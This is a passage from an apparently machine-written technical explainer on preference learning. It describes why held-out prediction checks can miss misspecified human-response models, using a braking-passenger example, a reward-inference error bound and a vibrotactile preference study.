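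The remaining option is to defer to the person, as Milli and colleagues' robot does, for example by showing them the options and letting them choose. This works well if the model is missing a feature, since the passenger who minds hard braking picks the gentler route 90% of the time without help. It works badly if the person's answers are unreliable. Someone with 60% accuracy makes the wrong choice 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the overconfident learner. In either case, a failed check has to block the stop directly. If it only lowers β, the session can end sooner, as sometimes happens with tempering.

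### Faults that pass the check

Held-out queries can't reveal a fault that affects them in the same way as the fitted ones. In the braking example, the learner predicted that the passenger would pick the slower trajectory 74% of the time. If the slower trajectory also brakes more gently in 80% of the held-out queries, that prediction is exactly right and the model passes. If the designer draws the held-out queries from real journeys, and the slower trajectory is gentler in only half of them, the passenger picks it 50% of the time, and the gap from the predicted 74% makes the fault easy to see.

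Repeated queries can expose this fault even when the 80% figure holds. When asked about the same two trajectories twice, the passenger gives the same answer 82% of the time, while the learner predicts 62%. A designer who recorded braking could also test predictions separately for gentle and hard stops. *Bet on Features* (2026) develops betting scores for this purpose. These scores can reject a forecaster that is right on average but wrong once a feature is taken into account, though only if someone thinks to test that feature.

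Shared mistakes can make the predictions look too good. In the earlier case where one person in ten misreads the labels, everyone is perfectly consistent, so all 100 pooled predictions are right instead of the 89 expected under the model. A designer using a one-sided test would accept this as harmless caution, although the learner has chosen the wrong option for ten people. The designer should also treat unexpectedly good predictions as a warning, and put some held-out queries in a different format.

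Good predictions don't guarantee that the learned preferences are right, either. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a response model can be arbitrarily close to a person's real behaviour and still lead to a very wrong reward, although their construction places the person's deviations exactly where the data lie. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, which rules out such abrupt deviations, they obtain a bound:

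expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour

The constant c is larger when the probability of the observed behaviour falls more steeply as the weights change. The bound is encouraging for designers who improve their response models, but a held-out test can't confirm that it applies, because the formula uses the divergence at the person's true weights and the test measures how well the model predicts at the weights it has learned. In the braking example, the divergence is large at the true weights and zero at the learned ones.

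More comparisons of A and B can't reveal a missing option C either, so the designer also needs a question that lets the person go beyond the learner's options. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), which learns what vibrations people like, included such a test. After 40 rounds, its model predicted 92.3% of held-out comparisons correctly. Participants also tuned their favourite signal by hand, and on average the model ranked that signal above only 81.2% of the possible ones. Hand tuning is imperfect, so some of the signals the model ranked higher may have been better. But the held-out accuracy alone would not have shown that the model and the participants disagreed about the best signal.
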